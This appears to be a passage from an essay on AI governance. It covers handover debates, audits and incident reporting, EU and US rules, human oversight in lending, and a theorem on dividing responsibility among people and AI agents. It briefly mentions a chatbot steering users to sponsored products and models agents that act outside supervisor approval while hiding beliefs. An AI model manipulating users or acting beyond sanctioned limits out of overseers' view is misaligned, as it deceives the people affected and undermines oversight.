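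Leaders at rival companies defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said people should have agency over the future. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating such slogans without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Elon Musk had recently repeated his prediction that people will be like pet Labradors beside superintelligent machines, though he also supports technology to enhance human brains.

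Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacks a different idea, the "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society. In a Harvard lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He argued that they have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. If they had heard five or ten years ago what AI can now do, he said, they would probably have predicted much more unemployment than there is. But he accepted that he could be wrong, and that liberal principles might not survive if companies run by AI outcompeted those run by people. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, Ball says that the views are his own and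 not necessarily OpenAI's.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, argues that even optimistic visions of life under a benevolent AI leave people little room to govern themselves. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, contends that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders reasonably suggest support for a handover. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one, but "handover" can mean anything from letting AI fly planes to letting it rule.

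Amodei and Altman both say they want AI to do more work and people to keep control of society. Amodei's useful distinction between tasks and government exposes a weakness in the argument attributed to some of his employees. Evidence that self-driving cars crash less often is a good reason to let them drive, because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, but it doesn't justify letting AI decide how much convenience a society should give up for safety, or what people deserve to earn.

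The distinction is harder to apply to a system that does both. Software that allocates a hospital's drugs performs a task, but it also has to weigh saving the most lives against helping the sickest. An economy in which AI systems judge what to reward, an idea from 2024, would be closer to government, even if the systems based their judgement on human values. A company's promise of human control therefore means little until it specifies which of these judgements people will make and lets outsiders check that they do.

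## Making organisations answer for automated decisions

Outsiders can check a company's promise of human control only if they can get evidence about what the company does. FHI's governance researchers worked on procedures for producing such evidence, often in large collaborations. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed ten such procedures. Five of its 59 authors, including Dafoe and Prunkl, were at FHI, but none was a lead author, so the proposals are only partly FHI's.

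By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the organisations followed them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to make claims that evidence could show to be false. "Our lending software is fair" is too vague to test, but a critic could check the claim that "our software approves equally qualified black and white applicants at rates within one percentage point of each other". Their report draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, technology and safety institutions rather than manufacturers' advertising.

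### Four ways to check a claim

An audit checks an organisation's conduct against a standard. A bank won't show its customers' files or its software to the public, but it can show them to an outside auditor who promises confidentiality. The auditor could run matched applications through the software and find out whether the claim about approval rates is true.

A bank that pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues point out that in financial accounting, firms prefer auditors with a good reputation. That helps only if investors and customers can tell good auditors from bad ones, which is hard when there is no agreed way to audit AI. They also consider licensing auditors, and a scheme in which the government sets the safety level and private regulators compete to achieve it, but they recommend only that a task force study the options.

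An audit trail is a log of how people designed, tested and used a system, like an aircraft's flight recorder. While an audit can reveal a pattern across thousands of decisions, an audit trail lets an investigator reconstruct a single one. In the case of the woman whose record a credit agency had merged with a stranger's, the trail could show which record the software used, which version produced the 12% estimate, and how long the loan officer had the file open, but not whether the officer thought about the case.

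Companies can also share reports of incidents, cases where an AI system behaved unexpectedly and did harm or could have done. If one bank reports that merged records misled its software, a regulator can ask every other bank what it has done about the problem. But the reporting bank alone suffers the bad publicity, while everyone benefits. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that a neutral body collect the reports and remove the names. This should make companies more willing to report, but people harmed by a system could not use an anonymous report to find out who was responsible. Outsiders also can't tell from a company's reports whether it has left out any incidents.

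The report also suggests checking claims by paying outsiders to find flaws, as software companies already do for security bugs. A bank that says it has found no racial bias could offer £5,000 to anyone who finds some. It would have to decide in advance what counts as bias and let people submit test applications. Brundage and colleagues think it can be worth paying for the discovery of a flaw that nobody yet knows how to fix, because users can at least learn about it. If nobody claims the reward, the software may be fair, or too few skilled people may have looked for bias.

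These procedures make it harder to lie about a standard, but they don't require anyone to adopt a good one. Lechterman adds that many competing standards can reduce accountability, because companies can choose the one that burdens them least. Brundage and colleagues see private audits as a supplement to government regulation.

### Asking researchers to predict harm

A bank's software may depend on methods that researchers published years earlier. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harm to society. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues examined whether the requirement was likely to work. Five of the paper's six authors were at FHI.

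They saw several possible benefits. Researchers know their methods' weaknesses better than anyone, so they could warn regulators before a product reaches the market. Other scientists could start work on a remedy, and authors who had to think about harm might choose different projects. If many statements mentioned the same danger, policymakers would have some evidence that experts agreed about it.

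Predicting the effects of a general method is hard even for social scientists who specialise in it. Someone who invents a faster way to train neural networks can't know that a bank will use it to refuse loans. Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which British nanoscientists had to list the risks of their work when applying for funding. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Some said afterwards that they had felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

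Authors also have reasons not to try very hard. Writing the statement takes time away from the paper, and a company may not want its employees to put the dangers of its products in writing. Prunkl and colleagues feared that weak statements could do harm by giving readers a false sense of security or by making ethics look like a formality to complete once the research was over. The requirement might also suggest that individual researchers are the best judges of their own work. Abuhamad and Rheault, who surveyed researchers about the requirement in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), agreed that others may share the responsibility.

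Prunkl and colleagues suggested that the organisers explain what the statements were for and how reviewers would assess them, and publish good examples. They wanted ethics experts to help review the statements, and proposed prizes for the best ones. They also thought the conference should collect evidence on whether the requirement worked, and keep the requirement only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

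In its first year the conference could not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Technically strong papers that reviewers flagged for ethical concerns went to a group of ethics advisers. Only 13 of more than 11,000 submissions did. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. Ethical review could therefore change what the conference published. But it took place after the research was complete, whereas the boards that review experiments on people can stop a study before it begins.

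The requirement lasted one year. In 2021 the conference replaced it with a checklist, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), which analysed the 2020 statements. One item is whether authors have discussed possible harm to society. A checklist takes less time and is easier to enforce, but it is closer to the box-ticking that Prunkl and colleagues warned about.

### Advice to the European Commission

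In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper that proposed strict rules for high-risk uses of AI. FHI's governance team, the Centre for the Governance of AI, replied in June with *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The team supported the general plan but wanted a different account of risk.

The White Paper would have treated a use of AI as high-risk if significant harm was likely. The Centre for the Governance of AI objected that this could miss unlikely catastrophes, such as an accident caused by AI in a nuclear power plant. It wanted regulators to consider both the probability of harm and its severity.

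It also called for regulators to count how often people use a system. Suppose one hiring tool wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 1,000 and assesses 10,000 people a year, while another wrongly rejects 1 in 20,000 and assesses 40 million. The second tool makes errors one-twentieth as often, but it wrongly rejects 2,000 people a year, compared with 10 for the first. A regulator who looked only at the risk of each use would mistakenly focus on the first tool.

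Some failures arise only when systems interact, so testing one system alone cannot reveal them. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices. The team therefore recommended that developers test such systems together in realistic market conditions. It also suggested that AI advisers disclose conflicts of interest, such as when a virtual assistant promotes its maker's products. Disclosure alone may not achieve much, since labels did not stop the chatbot in the shopping experiment described earlier from steering people towards sponsored products.

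The submission argued that businesses should not assess their own high-risk systems, because the possible harm was too great and the work would burden small companies. It recommended that independent assessors examine each system before it goes on sale, and again afterwards if it continues to learn.

Hewson (2024), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the Commission's White Paper had found no specific legal requirement for human oversight in many sectors. The Commission proposed to add one and gave examples of stricter and looser oversight. A person might have to approve a refusal of social security benefits before it took effect, while software could refuse a credit card application if a person could review the case later. FHI's team agreed with the "spirit" of the White Paper's requirements but made no recommendation about human oversight. FHI missed an opportunity here,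 because its own work with Amlin had explained why people who oversee a reliable system stop paying attention.

### Whom the public trusts to decide

FHI's governance team also surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI in June 2018. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the results in January 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. More people supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%), but 82% thought that AI and robots needed careful management. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and nearly as many had that much confidence in the US military. People had the least confidence in Facebook, and more than four in ten had none.

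These answers predate ChatGPT by more than four years. In the Pew Research Center's survey *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Majorities also had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly (59%) or that the government would regulate it effectively (62%). The questions differ from Zhang and Dafoe's, so the two surveys can't show how much opinion has changed.

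In another Pew survey, from September 2025, about three-quarters of Americans accepted at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather, but 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith. People seem more willing to let AI handle questions of fact than questions about how to live. Low trust in both companies and governments is a reason to look for independent auditors, though neither survey shows that people would trust auditors more.

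### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, a bank that uses such software must assign the work of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

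Lenders don't have to comply with these duties yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The Act includes some of what FHI's team asked for, although many others had asked for the same things. It defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. Contrary to the team's advice, developers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, including lending and hiring.

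An older law, the EU's data protection regulation, already gives borrowers some protection by restricting decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A loan officer's final signature is therefore not always enough to avoid the restriction.

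The law gives less help to people who want compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused what its system did, so that the victim didn't have to prove it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised directive on defective products, which applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, does cover software. It provides compensation for death, injury and damage to property, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't compensate someone wrongly refused a mortgage.

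The United States has relied on voluntary promises from the companies that develop the most advanced models. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed on standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

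*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted in December.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
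| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check whether it is keeping these promises |

The companies can therefore hire their auditors a month before they need any standards to audit, and those standards are internal. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A government body could compensate by running its own tests, but the obvious candidate, the US centre for AI safety, may not be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, had been told to report informally to a White House office. The accord also concerns the safety of the models themselves and gives no rights to people affected by a bank or hospital that uses one.

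### Oversight on paper

Suppose an auditor visits a bank that refused 10,000 loans last year. Trained officers with the authority to overrule the software signed every refusal. The bank has a written oversight policy and a training certificate for each officer. On paper, it would meet the AI Act's requirements for competence, training and authority.

According to the log, officers spent a median of nine seconds on each file and overruled the software twice. This doesn't prove that oversight has failed, because officers have little to overrule if the software is almost always right. To find out, the auditor could add 40 files with serious errors that an attentive person would notice, such as a mortgage in a city where the applicant has never lived. If the officers catch six of the 40, they probably catch between about 7% and 29% of such errors. Whoever commissioned the audit would still have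 to decide what rate is acceptable. Simpson and Müller describe a similar choice when they set a tolerance level for weapons.

Few organisations have a reason to pay for this kind of test. An officer who misses errors can still be useful to a bank as someone to blame, because the officer signed the letter and had the authority to stop it. But the officer did not choose the software or decide how many files to review in an hour. If managers allowed nine seconds for a task that needs ten minutes, they had more control over the mistake than the officer did.

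A fairer rule would make people answer for the choices they controlled. Managers would answer for workloads and for buying the software, its developers for the errors they could have found, and the officer for ignoring a problem he or she had time to notice. Lechterman points out that many people contribute to an AI system, and that their contributions are sometimes hard to separate only because nobody kept proper records. Audit trails could solve that problem. In other cases, the chain of causes is too long or tangled for records to be enough.

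### A theorem about unassigned responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that in some systems no division of responsibility can work. They consider groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome among them:

- Nobody bears responsibility for an outcome they had no part in causing.
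- Nobody's share is greater than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only if people and AI agents form a loop. In a hospital, for example, one system might suggest a diagnosis and another a treatment. A doctor then responds, and the first system adjusts to that response. The theorem also assumes that each AI agent sometimes acts as its supervisor would and sometimes follows its own policy, and that the loop settles into one stable result.

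Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's independence by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by the share of its beliefs that are hidden from the supervisor. An agent that acts outside those limits 80% of the time, with 90% of its beliefs hidden, scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Let Λ be the lowest score of any AI agent in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can then foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the condition on foresight, nobody's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − Λ either. If the loop has n members, their shares can add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Nobody outside the loop can take the rest, because nobody outside it helped to cause the outcome. The shares can reach 100% only if:

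n(1 − Λ) ≥ 1, which means Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n

This limit is called the "accountability horizon". It is about 0.667 for a loop of three members. Tibebu and Shemtaga invented the examples below, and the smallest loop in each has three members.

| Example | Λ | Largest share for one member | Largest total for all three | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.175 | 82.5% | 247.5% | None |
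| Trading firm | 0.621 | 37.9% | 113.7% | None |
| The same firm with more independent agents | 0.700 | 30% | 90% | 10% |

If this is right, audits can't close the gap as long as the agents remain equally independent. An audit could help only by making the agents more predictable, which lowers Λ. A firm could also assign the missing 10% to a nominal overseer, someone who had no effect on the outcome. The shares would then add up, but the firm would break the conditions on causation and foresight.

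The condition on foresight is the weak point, because it ties how much responsibility someone bears for an outcome to how likely the outcome was. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. He can foresee the stranger's death with a probability of only one in six, so under the condition he bears at most a sixth of the responsibility if the stranger dies. Nearly everyone would hold him fully responsible, because he knew the risk and had no right to take it. The same is true of a firm that releases agents it knows it can't predict.

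The revolver example also undermines the claim that responsibility can always be divided below the horizon. To prove that claim, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 100%, but in this example the total is lower.

The calculations also assign some responsibility to software. If the trading firm's loop consists of one person and two AI agents, the person can bear at most 37.9% of the responsibility. That leaves at least 62.1% with the agents, even though they can't compensate anyone. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this shows only that the model is consistent, since nobody has yet measured these quantities in real organisations.

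They also accept that the impossibility result no longer holds if a group can be responsible as a whole. Courts have long treated companies this way. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger the wrong information, the tribunal held the airline responsible without dividing the mistake among its staff and software. The theorem is therefore a reason not to make one employee answer for everything a group of AI agents does, but it doesn't excuse the company that deployed them.

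A bank that wants a particular officer to answer for a refusal could stop its software from adjusting to the officer's reactions while a case is still open. Influence would then run only from the software to the officer, and the impossibility never arises in that case, however independent the software is. The officer would still need enough time to read the file.
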